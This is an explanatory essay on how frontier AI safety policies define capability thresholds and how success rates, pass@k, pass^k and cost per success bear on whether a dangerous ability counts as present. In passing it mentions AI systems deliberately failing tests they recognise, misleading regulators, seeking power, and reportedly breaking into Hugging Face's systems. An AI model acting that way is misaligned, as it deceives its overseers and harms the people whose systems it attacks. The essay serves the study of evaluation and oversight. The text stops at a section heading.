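# How reliably must an AI system be able to do something dangerous before a safety threshold is crossed?

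## What a capability threshold says about reliability

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a regulator, requires stronger safeguards or a halt. AI companies began to publish such thresholds in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine contain capability thresholds. These most often concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Each threshold describes something a system might be able to do, but very few specify how often the system must succeed before it counts as able to do it.

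That gap matters as soon as somebody runs a test. Suppose evaluators have a system try to break into a simulated company network ten times from the same starting point, and it succeeds three times. Whether it "can" break into the network depends on why we are asking. Similarly, a person who can pick a lock on three tries out of ten is a threat to the door's owner, but too unreliable to hire as a locksmith. Whoever wrote the threshold has usually not said which sense of "can" they meant.

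A run is one trial of a system on one task in an evaluation. The success rate, *p*, is the probability that a single run succeeds under stated conditions. Three successes in ten runs suggest a *p* of about 0.3, with a wide margin of error. An attempt is one try at a harmful act in the real world, by a person using the system or by the system itself. A threshold is ultimately about the success rate of attempts, but evaluators mostly have to work with runs.

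### From the threshold to the test

Developers cannot directly test whether their models would help somebody release a pathogen, so they work backwards from the harm to something they can test. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version, April 2026), staff first name a catastrophic outcome, such as large financial loss from automated attacks on popular software. They then write "threat scenarios" that could cause it, list the abilities each scenario requires, and choose tasks that use those abilities. Scores on the tasks serve as a proxy for the abilities, which in turn serve as a proxy for the scenario.

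Meta first tests a model's cyberattack ability with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string of text. It measures pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten runs succeeds. A model that stays below 75% in every category is rated "moderate or lower" risk, and testing stops. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated "high" and moves on to realistic challenges, such as compromising a network of several machines with standard defences. The first test is deliberately sensitive. If runs are independent and the challenges in a category are equally hard for the system, a success rate of about 13% per run is enough to reach 75%. The system with three successes in ten would score about 97%.

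So the pass mark in an evaluation need not be the threshold itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels and sets separate "alert thresholds" for its early warning evaluations. A model should reach an alert threshold before it reaches a critical capability level, because it may improve between one full assessment and the next. A model can therefore trigger an alert at a success rate that nobody regards as dangerous in itself, so the alert figure doesn't supply the missing definition of "able".

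The score also depends on elicitation, the work evaluators do to bring out a system's full ability with prompts, tools, training and computing budget. Meta says it may train a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and that it gives the model software suited to the task and lets it keep working until more computation stops helping. Its evaluators also read records of runs for failures that a small fix would remove. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting", though the company judged the risk of substantially underestimating its models to be low.

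Best-of-N sampling, which means drawing several answers and keeping the best one, shows how closely elicitation and reliability are linked. If a system succeeds on 30% of single tries, giving it ten tries and some way of recognising a success makes success nearly certain. Whether that counts as eliciting an ability the system already had or as lowering the standard it has to meet is a matter of definition, which the thresholds do not settle.

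### Capability and propensity

In each of the seven failed runs, the system may have tried and failed to find a way in, or it may have been able to find one and declined. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it the task and elicits its best work, while propensity is how often it does something when it is free not to. Evaluators who want to measure capability have to remove refusals, or they will count a system that was unwilling to do the task as unable to do it.

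Suppose the evaluators instead give the same system routine maintenance work on the network, with no instruction to break into anything, and it breaks in anyway on three runs out of ten. The fraction is the same as before, but it now describes how often the system misbehaves. The system plainly has the ability, and nobody would say that three in ten is too unreliable to worry about.

Which of the two quantities matters depends on whether a person or the system intends the harm. When a criminal uses the system, the system's own inclinations matter mainly as an obstacle to the criminal. When the system itself would intend the harm, a developer can argue that a capable system is safe because it very rarely acts that way. Google DeepMind allows that argument at its lower threshold for misalignment (roughly, a system pursuing ends its developers did not intend), where it may accept a model that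 is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm. Meta likewise writes that a theoretical ability to contribute to a threat scenario does not on its own show that a model is likely to do so in practice.

Numbers are easier to find for propensities than for capabilities. As examples of acceptable results, Meta gives a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents. It also gives figures for its safeguards. On one set of questions relevant to biological weapons, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks designed to get round its refusals. Meta gives no such percentage for the chemical and biological abilities themselves. This is probably because propensities and refusals are naturally measured by how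 often they occur, whereas an ability sounds like something one either has or lacks.

### The words that carry reliability

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is one of the best-known attempts to say what AI systems must never do. It lists five red lines that participants agreed on at the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

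Two of the five lines limit capability. No system "should be able to" copy or improve itself without human approval and help, or carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious losses. The line on power seeking limits behaviour, since no system "should take actions" to increase its influence unduly. The line on weapons limits a system's effect on other people, whose ability to design weapons of mass destruction it should not substantially increase. Only the line on deception includes a word for frequency: no system should be able to "consistently cause" its designers or regulators to misjudge "its likelihood or capability" to cross the other four.

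On a literal reading, a system that succeeds in three serious cyberattacks out of ten has crossed a line, while a system that misleads its regulators three times in ten may not have. The drafters may have wanted the qualifier "consistently" because any system will sometimes leave somebody with a false impression, and a ban on that would cover every system. But they gave no rate, and "consistently" could mean half the time or nearly always. IDAIS did call for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. In its later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, it asked developers to demonstrate to national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines. The World Economic Forum (2025) put clarity first among the properties of a good red line, meaning that the behaviour should be "well-defined and measurable".

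Developers were freer to be specific. Their current documents are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, the Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks of April 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The table gives the operative words of some thresholds and the quantities they contain.

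| Threshold | Operative words | Quantity in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of chemical and biological weapons | "with the ability to significantly help" | none |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | none for success |
| Anthropic: automated AI research (one of two routes) | "able to fully substitute" for its research staff | cost within a factor of 5 |
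| OpenAI: Critical level in cybersecurity | "can identify and develop"; "can devise and execute" | "many" hardened systems |
| Google DeepMind: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | "provides" uplift | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation | "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" | none for success |
| Meta: high risk in cybersecurity | "reliable and consistent success" | one challenge, at pass@10 |
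| Meta: first checkpoint for loss of control | "autonomously and consistently complete" | tasks of two or more human hours |

Of these, only Meta's cyber threshold specifies a number of runs. Meta illustrates "reliable and consistent success" with a system that completes at least one realistic, difficult network challenge from end to end, at pass@10, without setting off standard defences. The natural reading is that one success in ten runs on one challenge is enough. That rule makes sense if an attacker can keep trying, but it is close to the opposite of what "consistent" ordinarily means.

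Meta may use "consistent" differently in its checkpoint for loss of control, which is whether a model can "consistently complete" software tasks that would take a human professional two hours or more. Later in the document, Meta restates the checkpoint as successful execution of such tasks "in most cases". That phrase could describe how long the tasks take people or how often the model must succeed. If it describes how often the model must succeed, a success rate of three in ten is too low. The same result could then put a system over one of Meta's thresholds and under another, even though both use "consistent" or "consistently".

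Meta's first framework, from February 2025, included a scenario in which small groups of people with low or moderate skill "can consistently execute" complex biological laboratory protocols, as quoted in METR's comparison. "Consistently" described how people performed with the model's help, which is arguably the right place to look for consistency. The 2026 version omits the word from the corresponding scenarios, which instead describe acquiring the capabilities "to succeed at complex chemical or biological workflows" and to make otherwise weak attacks do more damage. Meta does not explain in its change log why it dropped the word.

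Anthropic never sets a success rate, but its threshold for automated research may imply one. The company asks whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A system that succeeds on three runs in ten needs 3.3 runs on average for each success. If every run cost as much as the human work it replaces, and spotting failures cost nothing, that system would come in under the limit, and any system that succeeded on fewer than two runs in ten would not. In practice, spotting failures does cost something and a run may cost far less than a researcher's time. The minimum success rate depends on these costs, so two in ten should not be taken as Anthropic's view. Anthropic's table of thresholds does use the word "reliably" in connection with safeguards, where the concern is that attackers might "reliably jailbreak" a model, that is, talk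 it out of its restrictions.

Google DeepMind instead refers to "additional expected harm". Read literally, expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, and the company measures the addition against a world without generative AI. For example, if a hypothetical group would succeed in 1% of attempts unaided and 30% with the model, the model adds expected harm per attempt equal to 29% of the harm from one success. If the group would already succeed in 25% of attempts, the model adds only 5%. Under this definition, evaluators don't have to decide whether a 30% success rate is "consistent". But they do have to estimate the size of the harm and the unaided success rate, which they may know even less about.

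OpenAI's wording emphasizes breadth. When OpenAI assessed Astra, then an upcoming model, it said that one way a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is by being able to develop working exploits, without human help, for previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". "Many" doesn't specify whether the model must succeed every time on some of the systems or occasionally on most of them, and either pattern can produce three successes in ten attempts.

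Some developers consider whether a dangerous ability can be ruled out, which shifts the burden of proof to showing that the ability is absent. In that early assessment, OpenAI concluded that it could not "rule out" the Critical level for Astra, and Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* bases its rating of the unprotected model on similar grounds. Google DeepMind uses the same phrase in a threshold for models whose stealth and situational awareness are such that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". An ability is very hard to rule out if a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, and even ten failures in ten attempts may not be enough to rule it out. Someone must still decide how rare success has to be before the ability counts as absent.

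### Whether loose wording does any harm

Developers have a case for leaving the wording of thresholds open. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as flexible while the understanding of risk is young and changing. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. A reliability figure that is right for a phishing campaign would be wrong for a laboratory procedure in which one mistake ruins a month of work, and a test that is hard today may be trivial within a year. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

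When a safeguard depends on an ability that has no published measure, the developer's reading prevails, at least until an incident. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach the High level in cybersecurity, shows this, although it concerned how long the model could work independently rather than how often it succeeded. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reports that safety experts claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had failed to apply safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the extra protections applied only where high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. Yet when OpenAI published *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it was still developing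 threat models and evaluations for long-range autonomy. Models that later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had reportedly worked on their own for days, which Fortune noted would seem to meet the standard.

A threshold can also be unintentionally ambiguous, even when it contains a number. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research, which referred to "doubling the rate of progress". The company meant progress in the abilities of AI systems, but readers had pointed out that the phrase could also refer to the productivity of researchers.

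### What the law requires

Legislators have so far asked developers to set thresholds but have not said how reliable a dangerous ability must be. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code linked to its AI Act, comes closest to doing so. Under Measure 4.1, which METR reproduces, companies that sign must define risk tiers by what models can do, and may add model propensities or risk estimates. The tiers must be "measurable", and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached.

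Requiring a threshold to be "measurable" rules out some of the vaguest language, but it leaves open how reliable the system must be. A developer could set its tier at one success in ten runs or at ten in ten, and evaluators could measure either. A system that succeeds in three runs out of ten would cross the first threshold but not the second.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires less. Large developers must publish and comply with a framework that describes their approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company that writes only "can" in its framework is therefore legally bound to a standard whose meaning it has left open. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian and European rules and for New York's RAISE Act. This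 is somewhat circular, because the laws took the idea of a threshold from documents that had not said how reliably a system must do something to count as able to do it.

### What a definition would have to settle

A usable definition first needs a rule for how many runs must succeed, since three successes in ten are enough if the rule requires one but not if it requires ten. The choice of rule depends on the consequences of failure for whoever is trying. A fraudster whose message goes unanswered can send another, while an intruder who trips an alarm may get no second chance. The length of the task also matters, because a system that completes a ten-minute step three times in ten may almost never complete an operation that takes a skilled person a week.

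The figure of 0.3 also depends on the test conditions, and different tools or a larger budget might double it. Ten runs of one task are weak evidence for deciding whether to release a model. At present, the company whose model is being tested usually chooses the required level of reliability. In tests for deceptive behaviour, a system that can recognise a test might also fail seven runs on purpose.

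## Three ways to count success over repeated attempts

Suppose the system that broke into the simulated network on three runs out of ten has a true average success rate, the share of runs that succeed, of 30%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For this system, pass@10, the measure in Meta's first hacking test, is about 97%. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed, which for ten runs is about six in a million.

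If runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, both formulas come from multiplying probabilities. Each run fails with probability 1 − p, so all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is whatever remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a single run both formulas reduce to p, which is why researchers often write the average success rate as "pass@1".

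### Where the measures came from

Pass@k began in automatic programming, where a computer can check each answer. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) presented a system that turned step-by-step plain-language descriptions into C++ programs. It had a budget of B trials per problem, and in each it could compile one candidate program and run it against test cases. The main measure was the "success rate at B", the share of problems for which it found an acceptable program within the budget. A budget of 100 trials raised that share from about 25% to 44.7%.

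Two years later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) applied the same idea, under the name pass@k, to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 70.2%, counting a problem as solved if any sample passed the tests.

Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tested language models as customer service agents for an online shop and an airline. The agent talked to a simulated customer and changed records in a database. A run succeeded if the final database matched the one correct outcome and the agent had told the customer everything the task required. Pass^k is meant to measure "reliability and consistency", whereas pass@k measures the discovery of solutions. Consistency matters in this kind of work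 because a shop can't hold eight conversations about a refund and keep the best one. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single runs in the shop, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

People mix up pass@k and pass^k because the names differ by one character. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports GPT-4o's 25% as "pass@8". That label must be wrong, because the chance of at least one success in eight runs is never lower than the chance of success in one. The same mistake in a safety threshold would change the requirement from success in every run to success in at least one.

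### Estimating them from a limited number of runs

Evaluators never know p. They run a task n times and count c successes. Chen and colleagues show that substituting c/n for p in the pass@k formula gives a biased estimate. Pass@k climbs steeply when p is low and then flattens out, so an unlucky batch of runs lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky batch raises it, and the estimate is too low on average. The curve for pass^k bends the other way, so the same substitution gives an estimate that is too high on average.

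The remedy is to imagine drawing k of the n runs at random and to ask how often the draw would contain no success, or nothing but successes. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The unbiased estimators are then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Chen and colleagues gave the estimator for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues added the one for pass^k. Suppose three of ten runs succeed. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is about 92%. The shortcut, which treats the observed 30% success rate as the true rate, gives 83%. There are 45 ways to pick two runs, and three of them contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is about 7%. The shortcut gives 9%.

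Evaluators need many more runs than k for this estimate to be reliable. If they do ten runs and want pass@10, there is only one way to choose ten runs out of ten, so the estimate for the task is 100% if any run succeeded and 0% if none did. A system with a true success rate of 3% per run would score 100% about a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that the measure becomes very noisy as k approaches the total number of runs, enough to make model rankings unstable.

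### Two systems with the same average

Suppose evaluators test two systems on the same ten tasks. System A solves each task half the time. System B always solves five of them and never solves the other five. Both have an average success rate of 50%.

For system A, every task has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9%, and a pass^10 of 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Since all ten tasks are alike, these are also its overall scores. For system B, the five tasks that it always solves score 100% on both measures and the five that it never solves score 0% on both, so it averages 50% on each. More runs change nothing for B, while A's two scores move steadily apart:

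| Runs (k) | A, pass@k | B, pass@k | A, pass^k | B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 50% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |

A scores much higher on pass@10 and B scores much higher on pass^10, but their average success rates are the same. If a developer sets its threshold at 75% of the tasks, only A crosses it, and only under pass@10. At 40%, both systems cross it under pass@10 and the average, but only B crosses it under pass^10. If a threshold specifies a percentage but no counting rule, it can be unclear whether a system has crossed it.

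Which system is more capable depends on how it is used, so that comparison can't settle the matter either. If the ten tasks are stages of one operation, and the operator can try each stage up to ten times, A completes the whole operation about 99% of the time and B never completes it. But if someone needs one of the five tasks B can do to succeed ten times in a row, B will always manage it, while A has about a one-in-a-thousand chance.

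An evaluator who ran each task once would expect five successes from either system and could not tell them apart. Running many different tasks is therefore no substitute for running the same task repeatedly. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a related mistake in tests of AI-written code, where evaluators enter the number of test cases for a single program into the estimator, as though each test case were a separate attempt by the model.

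Real systems fall somewhere between A and B. If GPT-4o's chance of success had been 61% on every task in the shop, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The measured figure was more than ten times as high, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only rarely. Likewise, if Codex had had a 28.8% chance on every problem, 100 samples per problem would have solved practically all of them, but about 30% remained unsolved. Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which Codex's chances with a single sample were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Task heterogeneity, the difference in success rate between tasks that look equally hard, is therefore too large for pass@k or pass^k to be calculated from the average success rate, so evaluators have to calculate them for each task and then average the results.

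Even for a single task, the simple formulas may be inaccurate because runs may not be fully independent. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks with three repeats each and report "systematic violations" of the independence assumption. Counting how often all k runs succeeded is safer than raising a measured p to the power of k.

### What each rule takes "can" to mean

Pass@k counts a system as able to do something if it succeeds at least once in k attempts, much as anybody can roll a six given enough tries. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) defends the measure on roughly these grounds: a model may fail a hard question on one try and still have the "latent ability" to solve it. The measure suits a developer who wants to rule out an ability, as OpenAI tried and failed to do for Astra.

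Pass^k counts a system as successful only if it succeeds on all k attempts. A locksmith needs this kind of reliability in picking locks, while a burglar may need to succeed only once. Of the three rules, pass^k is also the closest to the word "consistently" in the IDAIS red line on deception.

The average success rate predicts how many attempts will succeed, but it doesn't correspond to any ordinary sense of "can". If a gang sends a thousand fraudulent messages and each has a 30% chance of working, about 300 will work. Whether the system behaves like A or like B hardly matters for estimating the damage.

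Even after a rule is chosen, the result can depend almost entirely on k. A system that succeeds on 30% of runs needs nine runs for pass@k to reach 95%. A system that succeeds on 1% needs 299, and one that succeeds on 0.1% needs about 3,000, so practically any success rate above zero is enough if k is large enough. Under pass^k, a large k can rule out even a highly reliable system, since one that succeeds on 99% of runs has only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

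In practice, pass@k levels off before every problem is solved. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), a study of how language models explore solutions, found that beyond a certain number of samples, further sampling rarely solved new problems. So pass@k at a large k roughly measures the share of tasks on which the system has any realistic chance of success.

Some of that chance may be luck. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, because a very large k makes it more likely that flawed reasoning will reach a correct solution by chance. Luck matters less when the test measures the harmful act itself, such as breaking into a network, because a lucky break-in still succeeds. It matters more on a test of knowledge about viruses, which is only a proxy for the ability to do harm, because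 a lucky answer isn't evidence of that ability. Blind guessing on a question with four options has a pass@10 of about 94%.

### Does pass@k flatter the system?

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, criticizes pass@k as "exponentially forgiving". If success means rolling one particular number on a twenty-sided die, the die has a pass@25 of 72% and a pass@100 of 99.4%, though only 5% of rolls succeed. He argues that people who try a tool ten times and see it work once conclude that it is junk. People also tend to need several steps to work in a row, and he thinks pass^k is a much better measure of that.

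Brooker is worried about companies overselling their products, and there he is surely right. But in a test for dangerous abilities, a generous score makes the system look more dangerous, and a developer that wants to release it has no reason to prefer that. A criminal can also tolerate more failures than an office worker, who gives up on a tool that fails nine times in ten, because the criminal can leave a script running overnight. Brooker accepts that pass@k is fair when tasks are simple, something can reliably check the results, and no human is waiting. Under those conditions, costs grow in proportion to the number of tries while the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially.

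Repeated attempts can help much less without a reliable way to pick out a successful one. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an "oracle" that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples, and they also measured performance without one. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of problems with a single sample, and 77.5% with 100 samples when the tests were used to pick the best. When the researchers instead picked the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, a gain of about seven percentage points over a single sample rather than 40.

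Hackers can usually tell whether an exploit worked by whether it gave them access to the machine. A novice with ten different laboratory protocols from a chatbot may have no way to tell which one is right without trying them all. I would therefore trust pass@k much more as a measure of danger in cybersecurity than in biology, even before considering the consequences of each failed attempt.

The best settings for a model also depend on how many attempts it gets. One such setting, temperature, controls how much randomness goes into a language model's answers. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100, because variety helps when only one of many samples has to succeed. A developer that reports pass@1 and pass@100, each at its best temperature, may be describing two different configurations of the same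 model.

### What developers have counted

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, included a rule for counting successes in tests of whether a model was close to being able to survive and copy itself on its own. The company listed five provisional tasks, such as building a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines, and aimed for tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and met the evaluation threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

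Anthropic's stated reason was that it expected a model which passes a task 10% of the time "can likely be easily improved" to succeed much more often. On this view, one success in ten is an early sign of a reliable ability that a little more training or better software would bring out. This reasoning concerns how fast abilities grow, not whether a patient attacker can keep trying, so it could hold even for a task that nobody would get to retry.

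The rule was somewhat less strict than the explanation suggests. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, so the evaluators would record a fail about a third of the time. Over five such tasks, the model would meet the threshold about 77% of the time. Systems A and B would both meet it, A by passing all ten of its tasks and B by passing exactly half.

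OpenAI has used a similar rule for hacking. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports pass@12 on more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges, each of which was run 16 times. o3 solved 89% of the challenges at high-school level, 68% at college level and 59% at professional level. OpenAI judged that this was not enough to reach its High threshold in cybersecurity, but did not say what percentage would be enough.

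If OpenAI used the standard estimator, a challenge solved once in 16 runs would contribute 75% to the score, and one solved twice would contribute 95%. The 59% score at professional level would then give very little information about consistency, because o3's average success rate could be as low as 5%, if it solved most of the challenges exactly once and the rest never, or as high as 59%, if it solved each challenge every time or never. OpenAI's method may have differed, since it describes the score as taken "over the best set of rollouts".

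In the same card, OpenAI used two scoring rules within a single test, which placed the models in two simulated computer networks. It used pass@12 when the models worked unaided or with hints, and pass@1 when it gave them part of the solution code. Neither model succeeded in either network without that code, even with 12 tries.

For multiple-choice questions about biological risks, OpenAI used "consensus@32", according to a table compiled in July 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Evaluators ask the model the same question 32 times and mark only its most common answer. Nothing picks out the correct answer from the 32, so the rule fits a user who can ask again but cannot check the answers. It also pushes scores towards the extremes. A model that picks the right option half the time and spreads its errors evenly over three wrong ones will nearly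 always be right by consensus. A model that picks the right option 30% of the time and the same wrong option 60% of the time will nearly always be wrong, although it would get full marks under pass@32.

Anthropic moved away from a single rule of ten tries. The same table shows that by mid-2025 it was reporting pass@30 for hacking challenges and pass@5 for at least one long-form virology test. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave their models one attempt at AI research tasks, as Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025). He objected that people who use AI for research often get several attempts or can easily pick the best of several results, and he endorsed Anthropic's original reasoning for allowing ten. To show how much the choice can matter, he cited Google DeepMind, which first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability,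 then got about 0.72 when it recalculated to allow several attempts.

Developers still count success in different ways in 2026. Meta's framework from April uses pass@10 for hacking challenges. Anthropic scored Claude Mythos Preview by pass@1 on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that require the model to reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of those tests, reports a score of 0.83 for Mythos Preview, up from 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate test, Anthropic had the model try to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with five trials for each of 50 kinds of crash.

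When a system's average is this high, pass@k adds little information. With an average of 83%, pass@10 on the same tasks must be between 83% and 100%. But if runs are independent, pass^10 could range from 16%, if every task is equally hard for the model, to 83%, if it solves each task always or never. The published score is therefore a good indication of whether the system meets a threshold requiring one success in ten attempts, but it can't show whether the system meets one requiring consistent success.

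## What a failed attempt costs and how reliable a dangerous act must be

A thief who has taken a suitcase home can try all thousand combinations of its three-digit lock in about an hour, though each guess has only a 0.1% chance of being right. If the same lock were on an alarm panel that called the police after three wrong codes, the thief would almost never get in, even though each guess would be just as likely to succeed.

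To judge how dangerous a system is from its success rate, we also need to know whether the person or system making the attempt can try again after a failure, how many resources each try takes, whether they can tell when a try has worked, and whether a failed try exposes them.

### The expected cost of a success

In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company whose hacking challenges OpenAI has used on its models, recommends that evaluators report the "expected cost per success" alongside the success rate. This is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successful runs. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, one success takes an average of 1/p attempts, so the expected cost is c/p. At $5 an attempt and a 1% success rate, the expected cost per success is $500.

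Irregular gives results for one advanced model on two challenges. On the first, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On the second, which required moving between machines on a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as "practically solved" when the cost of a success is this manageable. It does not give the number of runs, and a single success in 24 runs would give a rate of about 4.16%, so the estimates for the second challenge may be very rough.

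An earlier paper, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), applied the formula to ordinary tasks such as mathematics problems and compared the result with the price of hiring a human expert. That comparison is useful for threats too. If a criminal could already hire somebody to do the job for $400, a model that does it for $500 adds little.

For an attacker who wants money, the cost of an attempt also sets a minimum useful success rate. If an attempt costs c and a success is worth V, attempts pay for themselves when the success rate p is greater than c/V. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project supported by Anthropic, tested this on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. They ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 once against each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, using a simulated blockchain so no real money was at risk.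 The agent found two exploitable flaws, a success rate of about 0.07%.

A run cost $1.22 on average, so each success cost $1,738. The average success would have brought in $1,847, for a profit of $109. At those prices, the agent needed to succeed only about once in 1,500 runs to break even. Few people would call such a system reliable, but it would have made money. If the agent had missed either flaw, though, the exercise would have lost money.

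### What the average leaves out

An expected cost is an average, so an unlucky attacker may have to spend more. At a 1% success rate, $500 buys only a 63% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance requires 299 attempts, which would cost about $1,500.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. Suppose a system can always break into one particular network out of 100 but never into the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, and at $5 an attempt its expected cost per success is $500. For a criminal who would accept any of the networks, that figure is, if anything, too high, because they wouldn't try the same network twice. But a criminal who wants one specific network has a 99% chance of failing however much they spend. The smart contract figure has the same limitation. Xiao and colleagues spent most of their money on contracts that either had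 no profitable flaw or had one that the agent could not exploit, and a second run on those contracts might have found nothing either.

If a system never solves a task, c/p is infinite, which Erol and colleagues consider an appropriate sign that the task is infeasible. In a test, however, zero successes may only mean that the evaluators stopped too early. A system with a true success rate of 1% has a more than one-in-three chance of failing all of its first 100 runs. Irregular therefore wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of AI agents for attacking and defending computer systems, avoids dividing by zero by plotting the share of challenges an agent solved within each budget.

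The cost per attempt also depends on when the attacker abandons a run. On Irregular's second challenge, successful runs cost only $7.15 on average, because a run ended when the model reached the goal, while failed runs continued up to a limit of 1,000 steps. If every successful run had cost less than $10, an attacker who stopped each run at $10 would pay at most about $240 per success, a quarter of the published figure.

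Human attackers already give up early. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a ten-person group that attacks small and medium-sized firms. It assumes that half the attacks fail after one day of effort, a quarter fail after five days, and the rest take ten days and may succeed. The average is a little over four days per attack, which the model rounds up to five. After an allowance for support work and wasted time, the group can make about 150 attempts a year. At a 1% success rate, it would succeed once or twice a year. If AI did enough of the work to allow ten times as many attempts, the group could expect 15 successes a year, even though each attempt was no more likely to work.

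The cost per success also changes quickly. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Anthropic's models. An attacker could therefore get about 3.4 times as many successes for the same computing budget. If a developer set a threshold at, say, $500 per success, a price cut could push a model it had already released across that threshold. Irregular suggests repeating the tests periodically or reporting token counts alongside dollars.

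Cheaper models don't account for all progress, though. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) notes that new models tend to reach scores that were almost impossible for older ones at any price. METR also recommends that c include every cost, such as that of running an experiment, not just the fee for using the model.

Checking whether an attempt worked is often the largest of these costs. If an attempt costs $5 to generate and $500 to check, and 1% of attempts work, each success costs $50,500 on average, compared with $500 if checking were free. When nobody can check the attempts, making more of them eventually stops helping. METR quotes research in which common ways of choosing among a model's answers, such as taking the most frequent one, stopped improving after several hundred samples.

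### When a failure can end the effort

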